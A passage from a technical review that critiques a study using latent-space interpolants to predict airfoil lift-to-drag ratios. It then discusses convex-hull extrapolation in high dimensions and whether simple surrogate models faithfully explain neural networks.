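With four latent dimensions, 98% of the validation pictures landed inside the convex hull of the training points, but only 46% of the test pictures did. With six or eight dimensions, every test picture landed far outside. The table gives the average results on the test set for four dimensions:

| Method | Error, all test pictures | Bound, all test pictures | Error, inside the hull | Bound, inside the hull |
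|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay | 0.21 | 20.04 | 0.20 | 20.77 |
| Thin-plate spline | 0.23 | 12.87 | 0.18 | 6.08 |
| Gaussian process | 17.38 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | none | 0.19 | none |

The network and the Delaunay interpolant were equally accurate on the test set, but both did far worse than on the validation set, where errors were of the order of 0.01. Chang and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the many test pictures outside the hull. Judging by the table, this seems to explain little of the rise for the Delaunay interpolant. Its error must have averaged about 0.22 outside the hull to give 0.21 overall, which is hardly more than the 0.20 inside.

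The average Delaunay bound was 95 times the average error. A bound of 2,000% is of no practical use to an engineer, and a network could be wrong by a factor of ten without exceeding it. The bound was also a poor indicator of extrapolation. Its average outside the hull works out to about 19.4, slightly lower than inside, even though the formula adds a term for the distance to the hull. But the spline's bound rose from 6 inside the hull to about 19 outside.

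The Gaussian process's error outside the hull must have averaged about 3,200%, while its intervals suggested an error of around 1%. Chang and colleagues think the lift-to-drag ratio does not vary smoothly enough across the latent space for this method. Numerical problems may also have contributed. The intervals were very narrow even far from the data, which suggests that τ was too large for a computer to solve the equations reliably.

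Many test errors exceeded their Delaunay bounds, even though the average bound was enormous. Some bounds were very high, which raised the average, but others were near zero. Most violations occurred at points with bounds near zero, where the error exceeded the bound by about 0.2. Chang and colleagues also found that most of the Delaunay interpolant's total error came from these points. An engineer who accepted only the predictions with the lowest bounds would therefore have accepted most of the error.

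The team found that adding 0.2 to every bound made the bounds hold again, and many were close to the actual errors. But they chose 0.2 after seeing the test results, and it is about the same as the average test error. Choosing the shift using half of the test airfoils and checking it on the other half would be more convincing. The shift also can't identify the bad predictions, because it raises the bounds for good and bad predictions equally.

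### Five pictures and their neighbours

To find out what had gone wrong, Chang and colleagues decoded some of the latent points into pictures. They compared each decoded picture with the original and with the training pictures used for the Delaunay prediction.

The most revealing test picture had the largest error of those that landed inside the hull and had errors above their bounds. Its decoded version closely matched the five training pictures around its latent point, which also resembled each other, so the bound was low. But the real airfoil looked very different. The decoder is unlikely to be at fault, because it produced the kind of airfoil those training pictures show. The encoder had put the new airfoil among airfoils of another shape, which is feature collapse or something close to it.

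Of the pictures outside the hull whose errors exceeded their bounds, the second had the largest error. Its decoded version had roughly the right shape but the wrong angle, and it had an odd distortion at the top right that appeared in none of the training pictures. The prediction used only three training pictures, because the nearest point of the hull lay on its surface, where fewer corners are needed. The bound was high, as it should be, but the error exceeded it.

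The third picture had the smallest error among those that stayed within their bounds. The decoded airfoil had a similar angle and a roughly similar upper surface, but its shape had clearly changed. The encoder made a mistake here too, but the bound did not reveal it.

Two validation images, one inside the hull and one outside, decoded accurately. Chang and colleagues took the contrast with the test set as confirmation that the encoder's failure on that set had caused the bounds to fail.

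The first test picture is good evidence that this happened at least once. But Chang and colleagues chose the three test pictures for their unusually large or small errors, so we can't tell from them how often a broken bound comes with a bad encoding. Finding out would require sorting all 668 test pictures by whether the autoencoder rebuilt them well and whether their bounds held. If the encoder is the main cause, the violations should be concentrated among the badly rebuilt pictures. The team reports the reconstruction error for the validation set but not for the test set, although computing it requires only one pass through the autoencoder and no lift-to-drag ratios.

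Their account of the validation set is also inconsistent. They first say that the bounds held with few exceptions, and point to an occasional violation in a plot for four dimensions. Later they say that every validation prediction was within its bound. A few violations among 616 pictures would not change the overall result, but they would mean that bounds sometimes fail even when the encoder works well.

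The alarm also has limited practical use, because an engineer can tell that an error has exceeded its bound only if the true value is known. In that case the error itself, which rose about twentyfold, is already a warning. For a new wing whose ratio is unknown, the engineer can't calculate the error to compare it with the bound.

### Known airfoils and new ones

The contrast between the validation and test sets may be due more to how the team divided the pictures than to a change in the kind of wing. The same airfoil appears at several angles of attack, and Chang and colleagues report only the number of pictures in each set, not whether they kept all the pictures of an airfoil in the same set.

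If the validation set was drawn at random, the encoder had already trained on nearly every airfoil in it, seen at another angle. For example, if an airfoil has four pictures and each has a one-in-ten chance of going to validation, then when one of them does, the chance that the other three all join it is only one in a thousand.

The overlap may be even greater. The repository's ready-made data file is named "1_300", while the full file, "1_1550", is 4.2 gigabytes. At eight bytes per pixel, the full file would hold about 32,000 pictures, or 21 for each of 1,550 airfoils. At that rate, 300 airfoils would provide about 6,200 pictures, close to the study's 6,837. The study's pictures may therefore come from about 300 airfoils, with some 23 angles each, rather than from all 1,600.

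The test set can't have been drawn at random from the same pictures, because about 98% of it would then have landed inside the hull, as with the validation set. With more than 600 pictures in each set, a fall to 46% by chance is practically impossible. The simplest explanation is that the test set consists largely of airfoils that were not in the encoder's training data. The validation results would then apply to new angles of familiar airfoils, and the test results to new airfoils. Chang and colleagues have published their code, including a folder for the airfoil experiments, so other researchers can check this.

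This explanation supports the claim that the encoder failed on the test set, but weakens the claim that it had worked before. The encoder may never have learned to handle new shapes, and this could not have been detected with the validation set. Early stopping would not have helped, because it relied on the same validation pictures. The choice of four dimensions was also based on them.

Recent aerodynamic datasets separate tests on familiar airfoils from tests on new ones. In *Airfoil2Vec*, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Savarino and colleagues (2026) held back one angle for 860 airfoils in the training set and every angle for another 47 airfoils. In the single examples they report in detail, one model's error in vertical air speed was 3.4% for a familiar airfoil at a new angle, 8.3% for a new airfoil of moderate shape, and 5.4% for a new airfoil of more extreme shape. The error was lower for the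 more extreme shape, so single examples are an unreliable guide. *Ground-Wing* (2026) has a test set of 80 simulations with wing profiles that do not appear in the training data.

Models sometimes predict well on shapes they have not seen. In *HiLiftAeroML*, Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) simulated 180 versions of one aircraft with different settings of its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that increase lift. Their best model's surface pressure error was 4.8% on unseen configurations and 4.5% on the main test set. But the configurations differ in only eight numbers, whereas the Illinois airfoils come from many unrelated designs.

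### Rough or faulty values

The bounds could also fail with a perfect encoder if the lift-to-drag ratio changes abruptly. At a high enough angle of attack, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and the wing stalls, so lift drops and drag rises. Ashton and colleagues found that their best model's error in surface pressure was 3.0% at an angle of 12° and 11.7% at 22°, where many of their configurations had stalled.

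The ratio may also vary sharply from one airfoil to the next. If the five corners of a simplex all show one airfoil at neighbouring angles, their values reflect how the ratio varies with angle but not with shape. The bound could then be close to zero for a new airfoil even if the encoder had placed it sensibly. With 23 angles for each of 300 airfoils, the data would be dense in angle and sparse in shape, which would make this more likely.

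Errors in the known values are another possible cause. According to the repository, its ratios come from Xflr5, a program for low-speed wings that uses a simplified model of the air close to the surface. Such programs can become unreliable near a stall.

Random errors of 20% in the values are unlikely, because they would have shown up in the validation set, where predictions were accurate to about 1%. An error that affects every angle of one unusual airfoil similarly would be harder to detect. The validation pictures of that airfoil would have training neighbours with the same error, so the predictions would match the wrong values. If the airfoil were in the test set, its training neighbours would be other airfoils, and the error would appear.

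A network that predicts the ratio directly from the pictures would provide a useful comparison. If it did well on the same test pictures, that would show that a network can learn the values from the shapes, and the problem would probably lie in the autoencoder. The repository's own network had a mean squared error of 0.36 on its test data, but we can't compare this with a relative error of 0.21 without knowing the scale of the values.

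### An experiment to separate the causes

The most direct test would use airfoils whose shapes are already known as a few numbers. The dataset of Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues is well suited to this because it covers 907 airfoils from a standard family defined by three numbers, which give how curved the airfoil is, where the curve is greatest and how thick it is. Each airfoil is simulated at 11 angles of attack. The three shape numbers and the angle make four numbers, as many as the encoder in the wing study produced.

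A researcher could carry out the experiment as follows:

1. Hold back whole airfoils at random, with all their angles, and also a few angles of the remaining airfoils.
2. Fit a Delaunay interpolant to the four known numbers, with the lift-to-drag ratio as the value. There is no encoder at this stage, so no encoder can fail.
3. Draw the airfoils as pictures, train a four-number autoencoder on the training pictures, and fit a second interpolant to its latent points.
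4. Compare how often the bounds break for the two interpolants on the same new airfoils, and whether the second interpolant's violations occur mainly for badly rebuilt pictures.

The relaxed bound may sometimes break even in the second step, since it isn't a strict limit. The comparison between the two interpolants takes account of this. Further steps could add airfoils or recalculate the ratios with another program. The likely causes would then have different effects:

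| Cause | Bounds with the known shape numbers | Effect of adding airfoils | Effect of recalculating the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder misplaces new airfoils | Break much less often than with the encoder | Fewer violations if the encoder trains on them too | None |
| The ratio varies too sharply between airfoils | Break about as often | Fewer violations | None |
| Some of the ratios are wrong | Break about as often | Little | Fewer violations |

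The density test of Gillette and Kur could help to identify the second cause. It expresses the speed at which Delaunay interpolants converge as a rate:

rate = log_b(previous change / latest change),

where each change is the typical difference between one interpolant and the next, and b is the factor by which the spacing of the points shrinks. Points dense enough to capture the function give a rate of about 2, which corresponds to a fall to a quarter each time the spacing halves. A rate near 0 means that the interpolants can't tell the function's features from noise.

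For an existing dataset, the test shuffles the points and adds them in batches. Gillette and Kur applied it to about 13,000 nuclear fusion simulations with five inputs, and the rate approached 2 only when they used nearly all the simulations. The test assumes that the points are spread fairly evenly. The known shape numbers are, but the latent points might not be, especially if the pictures of each airfoil form a cluster. Faulty values can also cause a low rate, so the researcher would still need to recalculate some of the ratios.

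## Whether new inputs fall between the training points

An interpolant is most trustworthy inside the convex hull of its training points, where it can average values from training points on all sides of a new input. Chang and colleagues used an encoder with only four outputs, yet 54% of their test pictures fell outside the hull. With many more dimensions, almost every new input falls outside, even if it is of the same kind as the training data.

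### Why the hull misses most of a high-dimensional space

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. In a d-dimensional ball, the outer tenth of the radius contains 1 − 0.9^d of the volume, which is 19% in two dimensions, 34% in four and 88% in 20. A random new point is therefore likely to be near the surface, with few training points further out. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that a model of high-dimensional data has to extrapolate even when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

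A point is outside the hull if a flat cut through it leaves every training point on the same side. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and the new point is at distance r from the centre. If the cut is at right angles to the line from the centre, the cap beyond it holds at most

½ · (1 − r²)^(d/2)

of the volume. When N times this share is much less than 1, the cap probably contains none of the N training points, so the new point is outside the hull.

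Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, worked out how many random points a ball can hold before one of them is likely to lie inside the hull of the others. For large d, the number is about 2^(d/2), or 33,000 in 30 dimensions. With that many points, by the formula for the cap, a cap at r = 0.71 contains at most half a training point on average, so the hull barely extends beyond that radius. The region within r = 0.71 holds 2^(−d/2) of the ball's volume, so about one of the 2^(d/2) points lies in it.

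A single new point has only a 2^(−d/2) chance of landing in that region. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun overlooked this difference and presented the theorem as a result about a new point. Such a point supposedly falls inside the hull almost certainly once N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 1,100 points in 30 dimensions.

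A typical new point falls between the training points only if there are far more of them. Half of all points in the ball lie further out than r = 2^(−1/d). For a cap at that distance to contain one training point on average, N must be at least 23 in four dimensions, 55,000 in ten, a trillion in 20 and 3 × 10²⁰ in 30. The mistake therefore makes the paper's case look weaker than it is.

### Random points in a cube

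Chang and colleagues spread 256, 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 training points evenly through a cube with 2, 5, 8 or 11 dimensions, then drew 1,024 random queries and checked which were inside the convex hull of the training points. The share inside rose with more points and fell rapidly with more dimensions. With 16,384 points in 11 dimensions, it was about 30%.

This is partly because the hull can fill the cube only if there are training points near every corner. An 11-dimensional cube has 2,048 corners, so 16,384 points average eight per corner, compared with 512 per corner in five dimensions. Chang and colleagues judge that adding enough data to fix the problem becomes impractical beyond about eight dimensions, and they recommend reducing the number of dimensions instead.

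They also found that the queries' distances from the centre bunch together as dimensions are added. In 11 dimensions the distance can range from 0 to 3.3, but most queries lie between about 1.4 and 2.4. The queries "inside" the data in their accuracy tests were therefore far from typical, because they were only 0.1 from the centre. Even in five dimensions, only about one random point in 600,000 is that close.

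### The dispute over a network's own layers

Balestriero and colleagues argued that learned representations don't solve the problem. In simulations with artificial data, they found that the number of training points needed for new inputs to fall between them grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Placing flat four-dimensional data in a larger space didn't change the number needed. But data along a one-dimensional path that wound through many dimensions needed more points as the number of dimensions rose.

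They then tested real images. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels, whether they kept only the central pixels of each image or shrank the whole image. The share was negligible well before the images reached full size.

Finally, they took the 512 numbers that ResNet18, an image network trained on the ImageNet collection, computes for each image. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull when they used only some of these numbers, chosen at random:

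| Images | Training images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding more of the 512 numbers can only lower these shares, because a mixture of training points that matches a new image in all 512 numbers also matches it in any 30 of them. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

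Balestriero and colleagues concluded that modern networks almost always extrapolate, and that because the networks perform well anyway, whether an input lies inside the hull of the training points is a poor guide to accuracy. But for an interpolant with four latent numbers, the most relevant result is the one for ten dimensions, where at least 90% of test images were inside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot objected that the width of a layer exaggerates how many independent ways its values can vary. The test of this had four steps:

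1. Train several networks to classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, and then freeze them.
2. Train an autoencoder to compress those 128 values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and rebuild them.
3. Give the rebuilt values to the frozen output layer and see whether the network is still as accurate.
4. Count how many test images lie inside the training images' hull in the compressed space.

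Four or eight dimensions were enough to keep the original accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. Almost all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training points with two, four or eight dimensions, and about half did with 16. Bonnasse-Gahot also tested the method on artificial data of known dimension, and it recovered that dimension correctly.

The third step is essential because compression can push points into the hull even when it destroys information. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, but none of the eight standard methods they used to plot the corners in two dimensions preserved this property, so the plots made interpolation look common. Bonnasse-Gahot checked accuracy and showed that the compressed numbers still held the information the classifier needed.

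However, the low dimension may be largely a result of the task. Both image collections have ten classes, and a network's class probabilities depend only on the differences between ten scores, so nine numbers are always enough to reproduce them, however complicated the images are. That makes it less surprising that eight suffice, and we can't infer from it what to expect from a network with thousands of possible outputs.

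### How a point can be inside one hull and outside another

Both sides can be right about the same network, because an encoder that straightens a curved set of points changes their convex hull. Suppose the data lie on a quarter circle, at the points (cos t, sin t) for angles t from 0° to 90°. The training points are the two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new point is at 45°, or about (0.71, 0.71).

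An encoder that outputs the angle puts the new point at 45 degrees, halfway between the training points at 0 and 90, so the point is inside the hull. In the original plane, the hull is the straight line between the training points, where the coordinates add up to 1. The new point's coordinates add up to 1.41, so the point is outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot gives a similar example with two neurons that each respond most strongly to a different position along a line.

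More data would bring the hull much closer to the new point, but the point would stay outside it in the plane, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. With training points only at the two ends, the new point is 0.29 from the hull. With training points every 10° and the new point midway between two of them, the distance would be 0.004. A test that only checks whether the point is inside the hull would give the same result in both cases.

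*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes a network that learned sin x from values of x between −π and π and predicted poorly outside that range. An identical network that received sin x and cos x instead of x had an error below 1% there. The paper calls this turning extrapolation into interpolation, because inputs from outside the range now land on the same circle as the training data. Most of these inputs would still count as extrapolation by the hull definition, but they now have training points close to them.

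The example makes the method look better than it is, because the second network only had to copy one of its inputs. The new coordinates also work only for functions that repeat. They would fail for f(x) = x, because 0.5 and 0.5 + 2π would map to the same point, and no formula could then give them different outputs.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, judges both accounts probably right. Most predictions are outside the hull but close to interpolation along the curved, lower-dimensional set where the data lie. Freeborn adds that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond that set. The question is simpler for an interpolant, because the relevant hull is in the coordinates its formula uses. In the airfoil study, those are the encoder's four numbers.

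An input can still fall inside the latent hull when it is unlike the training data. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) divides the points outside a hull into two kinds. Extrapolation goes further in directions in which the data already vary, while hyperpolation leaves the flat space that contains all the data. In the earlier example where y = x₁ + 5x₂, every training input had x₂ = 0, so predicting at (0.5, 1) is hyperpolation. An encoder that keeps only x₁ maps this input to 0.5, in the middle of the training points, so the prediction looks like interpolation.

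### Distance as an alternative to the hull

When each image was compressed to 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training image better predicted a correct answer. Distance mattered more. Images close to a training image were usually classified correctly even when they were outside the hull, and images far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified even when they were inside it. Hull membership had no reliable effect across networks and datasets. The effect of distance held in most cases, with some exceptions among the weakest networks.

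Other studies find that networks do better on inputs close to their training data. A program-writing network in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) occasionally solved tasks outside its training range when the training set contained a very similar task. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) tested a network trained on handwritten digits and found that its predictions got worse as inputs moved away from the training data. The network recognised some printed digits fairly well and others poorly.

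Astronomers used distance where a hull test would have been useless. In *The DREAMS Project*, Rose, Lisanti and colleagues (2025) ran 1,024 simulations of galaxies about as massive as the Milky Way and used them to train an emulator, a fast statistical model that generates the properties of further galaxies. They wanted to study galaxies with a history like the Milky Way's, including an early collision with a smaller galaxy, but only 11 of the simulated galaxies qualified. The emulator could generate many more, and the team wanted to know whether it was extrapolating.

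They described each galaxy by 13 quantities, such as its rate of star formation and the size of its disk, and rescaled each quantity to have a standard deviation of 1. They call this a latent space, although its coordinates are named physical quantities rather than the output of an encoder. For each generated galaxy, they measured the distance to the nearest of the 11 simulated galaxies. These distances were mostly similar to those between the simulated galaxies, so the team concluded that the emulator was mainly interpolating.

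By the convex hull definition, it was almost certainly extrapolating every time. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 13-dimensional space. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) argues more generally that the hull is useless as a test when there are more dimensions than data points.

Rose and colleagues counted a galaxy as extrapolated if its distance exceeded 2.7, equivalent to a difference of 0.75 standard deviations in every quantity. Extrapolated galaxies were more common at the extremes of some properties, but excluding them did not change the main results. That check is more convincing than the comparison of distances, which is most lenient where data are scarcest, because when the simulated galaxies are far apart, a generated galaxy can be equally far from all of them and still pass. However, the emulator also learned from the many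 simulated galaxies without such a history, so the distance to the nearest of the 11 may exaggerate how unfamiliar a generated galaxy was.

No single distance beyond the training region is safe for every problem. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far predictions can go while remaining stable, and the answer depends on how smooth the true function is. An engineer who doesn't know the smoothness can't calculate this distance, just as they can't calculate an error bound without knowing its constants.

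### Whether the distinction disappears in very high dimensions

In *Deep Manifold Part 2*, Ma and Shi (2025) argue that the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation disappears when a network learns from data with a nearly infinite number of dimensions. They propose replacing the hull of the training points with their span, which includes every point you get by adding and subtracting multiples of them. In their view, a network that learns from many disciplines at once moves through this larger space, and it makes little difference whether a point is inside the hull.

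They support this by noting that the span contains the hull, but that is true in any number of dimensions. It doesn't show that predictions are good in the rest of the span, and they offer no measurements of this.

For an interpolant, it matters whether a query lies inside the convex hull of the training points or only in their span. Suppose two training points at 0 and 1 have the values 10 and 14. Their span is the whole line, so it includes a query at 100. The weights for this query are −99 and 100, and the prediction is −99 × 10 + 100 × 14 = 410. An error of 0.1 in the second value would change the prediction by 10. Inside the hull, no weight exceeds 1, so the same error could change the prediction by at most 0.1.

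### What a large language model would need

A layer of a large language model typically holds thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word. If an interpolant used them all, almost every new input would fall outside the convex hull of the training points. The method could work only if the inputs of interest varied in a few independent ways within that layer, and if an encoder could capture that variation in a few coordinates without merging inputs that need different predictions.

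*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) provides some evidence for the first condition. It reports that the dimension of the data in such representations is typically orders of magnitude lower than the number of variables. One of its examples is iGPT, which is built like a language model but generates images.

Whether new inputs fall between the training points depends heavily on how many orders of magnitude smaller the dimension is than the number of values in the layer. For a layer with 4,000 values, a dimension a thousand times smaller is 4, as in the airfoil study, while one a hundred times smaller is 40. In a 40-dimensional ball, it would take at least 4 × 10²⁹ training points for the cap beyond a typical new point to contain one on average. Real data can be more favourable than a ball, but even with only 30 of ResNet18's values, at most 14%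 of test images were inside the hull of the training points.

Bonnasse-Gahot's results come from small image classifiers with ten classes, so they don't settle whether new inputs fall between the training points. The argument that nine numbers are enough does not apply to a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words.

An engineer would also have to decide where to cut the network. In most language models, the step from the last layer to the scores for the next word is already close to a linear formula. An interpolant there could supply similar examples, but it would replace the part of the model that is easiest to understand. With an earlier cut, the interpolant would explain more of the network, but it would have to fit a much more complicated function, which takes more data.

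A narrower task is more promising, such as predicting from one layer's activations whether a model will correctly answer a certain type of arithmetic problem. An engineer could compress those activations with an autoencoder, feed the reconstructed activations back into the model and check that its answers stay the same. If they do when the activations are compressed to fewer than about ten numbers, an interpolant would be worth trying. The distance from each new problem to its nearest training examples would help show when to distrust the interpolant's prediction.

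## Whether a simple model that agrees with a network explains it

An interpolant can predict as accurately as a network's head but compute its predictions differently. Someone who offers a simple model as an explanation of a network may be claiming that the model matches the network's outputs on familiar inputs, that it would also match them on new kinds of input, or that it computes them in the same way.

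### Three claims and the evidence for each

A program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, one at a time. A printed list of the answers up to n = 100 matches the program in that range but has no answer for n = 101. The formula n(n + 1)/2 matches it for every n, but it doesn't describe how the program works. The program keeps a running total, and if someone adds 1 to that total halfway through, the final answer rises by 1. The formula has no running total, so nobody could use it to predict this.

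| Claim | Evidence needed | Printed list | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on familiar inputs | A comparison of outputs, one input at a time | True | True |
| Same outputs on new kinds of input | The same comparison on inputs unlike those used to build the simple model | False | True |
| Same mechanism | Changes inside the network whose effects the simple model predicts | False | False |

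The claim about mechanism corresponds to the condition of Madsen and colleagues that an explanation must correctly predict the effects of changes, which they write as

|observed effect − predicted effect| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a stated tolerance. They point out that finding information inside a network is not enough. A probe, which is a small model trained to read some quantity from a hidden layer, might recover a wing's thickness even if the later layers ignore thickness.

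### What to measure for the wing interpolants

Chang and colleagues compare their interpolants with the network only by average error. On the test pictures, the Delaunay interpolant and the network both had an average relative error of 0.21, but they may have made different predictions for the same wing. Suppose two wings both have a true lift-to-drag ratio of 50. If the interpolant predicts 60 and 40 and the network predicts 40 and 60, both have an average error of 20%, yet they differ by 20 on each wing. With average errors of 0.21, the average gap between the two predictions could be anything from 0 to 0.42 of the true ratio.

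On the validation pictures, both models' errors were only about 0.01, so the average gap between their predictions can't have been much more than 0.02. Any two models that predict almost perfectly must almost agree, whatever calculations they perform.

When the errors are larger, the gap depends on whether they go in the same direction. If both models have errors of typical size s that average zero, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

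average squared gap = 2s²(1 − ρ).

With s = 0.2, the typical gap is 0.28 if the errors are unrelated and 0.09 if their correlation is 0.9. A high correlation is likely here because a misplaced latent point causes errors in both the interpolant and the head. Their outputs would then be closer to each other than either is to the truth.

An engineer could measure the agreement directly:

1. For each test picture, record the gap between the interpolant's prediction and the head's, and report how often it is below a useful limit, such as 5%.
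2. Do the same at latent points midway between training points, where neither model has a known value to reproduce. This needs no true ratios, so the engineer can check thousands of points.
3. Report the results separately for points inside and outside the convex hull.
4. Train a second head from a different random start and measure its gap from the first. If the interpolant is as close to the first head as the second head is, a closer match would be too much to expect.

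Gillette's Delaunay loss already makes this kind of comparison.

Separating the points outside the hull matters because the two models extrapolate differently. Take the earlier triangle with values 10, 14 and 20 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A head that has learned the flat surface 10 + 4x + 10y matches the Delaunay interpolant everywhere inside the triangle. At (8, 6), the head predicts 102, but the interpolant moves the query to the nearest point of the triangle, (1, 0), and predicts 14. In the wing study, 54% of the test pictures fell outside the hull, though not necessarily as far outside as (8, 6) is here.

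Testing whether the interpolant describes the head's mechanism requires a different experiment. If the Delaunay interpolant's list of training examples and weights applies to the head, the head's prediction depends on those examples in those proportions. For the query (0.2, 0.3) in the triangle, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Raising the value at (1, 0) from 14 to 24 would therefore raise the interpolant's prediction by 2, while changing the value of a training example outside the triangle would have no effect. The engineer could make the same changes to the head's training data, retrain it several times from different random starts, and see whether its average prediction changes by similar amounts. If it did, the list would describe the head too.

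### The linearity score

The fidelity formula introduced earlier is Eshbaugh's linearity score, λ(f). It is the R² between a network f and the linear model that best imitates it. A network that computes a linear function scores 1, even if the true relationship in the data is curved.

On artificial data, where y was x · sin(x) plus noise for x between −4 and 4, the network's predictions matched the data closely, with an R² of 0.98. Its linearity score was about zero because the curve is symmetrical around x = 0, so the best straight line through it is flat.

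For medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate imitated the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92. But an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data described the true costs better than the surrogate did. Its R² was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the surrogate and 0.87 for the network.

These figures deserve some caution because the surrogate was probably not the best linear fit on the data used for scoring. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, a linear correction to the network could recover the difference between their scores, 0.11 of the variation, and raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training rarely leaves such a large and simple error in place. The example still shows that a surrogate can follow a network closely and lose most of what made the network worth using.

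Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income, and then tested it on the poorest and richest tenths:

| Test homes | Linearity score | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

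In the richest areas, the surrogate was as faithful to the network as in the middle group, but it was now more accurate than the network. The network's predictions were much worse than in the middle group, and the fidelity score did not reflect this.

Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the poorest areas to the network behaving less linearly there. Another possible cause is that the score divides the disagreement by the variance of the network's outputs. If the outputs had half the variance in the poorest areas, the same disagreement would lower the score from 0.65 to 0.30. Studies that compare fidelity between groups should therefore also report the disagreement in the original units.

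### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A simple model can also match a network on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer's attention heads select which earlier symbols to use at each step. Each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each available position, then draws mostly on the positions whose keys best match the query.

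The first task was to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The team trained two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences. They then simplified the second layer's keys and queries by keeping only the few directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences. Researchers often simplify a network's internal vectors this way to plot them.

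With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original network still closed the brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified one often gave different answers. A researcher who studied only the four dimensions would have underestimated how well the network handles new patterns.

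A different simplification, in which the attention head used only its best match instead of a weighted mixture, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model was faithful to the original on new patterns, but not on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on those sequences, and the simplified model was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time. On average, the simplified networks matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the code. For repeated words, counting only cases that the original network got right, simplifying this head cut agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.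 Since 75% is poor agreement, this simplification would have failed a test on familiar inputs too. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. In another task, translating instructions into commands, a gap appeared for longer sequences but not for new combinations of words.

The likely cause is that the training data can vary little along a direction that still matters for new inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might help in some cases. The autoencoder in the wing study carries a similar risk.

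### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has problems similar to one shown by a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without allowing for chance. The paper argues that an explanation of a network is best treated as a statistical estimate, with an uncertainty and a comparison against chance.

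On this view, every explanation is a surrogate that answers questions about the network. The researcher chooses which questions to ask, which kinds of surrogate to allow, and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation e is the one that minimises

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the difference between two answers. The linearity score fits this scheme. The questions are "what is the output for input x?", the surrogates are linear models, D is the squared difference, and λ(f) = 1 − L/(variance of f).

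The minimum may not be unique, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. More data of the same kind will not help, because the competing explanations give the same answers to every question asked. The paper demonstrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate explanation lists the units that matter and treats the others as fixed at 0:

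| Model | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 | X = 0, with A forced to 1 | X = 0, with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations match the network's normal outputs. Simplicity isn't enough to choose between them, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. Forcing each unit to 1 rules out those two, leaving only the explanation with both units.

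The choice of intervention also matters. A common experiment is to switch a unit off and see whether the output changes. With X = 1, switching off either A or B alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on. Someone who tried each unit separately would conclude that neither does anything. Real networks also contain such backup routes, and nobody knows in advance which combination of changes will reveal them.

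The wing study has a similar problem. The three interpolants and the network had almost the same average error on test pictures inside the hull, so average error gives no reason to prefer one interpolant's account of the network over another's. Yet the accounts differ greatly, because the Delaunay interpolant explains a prediction with at most five training pictures, while the spline uses all 5,553.

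Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that networks with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory explanations of the same input. A correct explanation of a network may therefore not apply after the network is retrained, even on the same data.

### Testing against random networks

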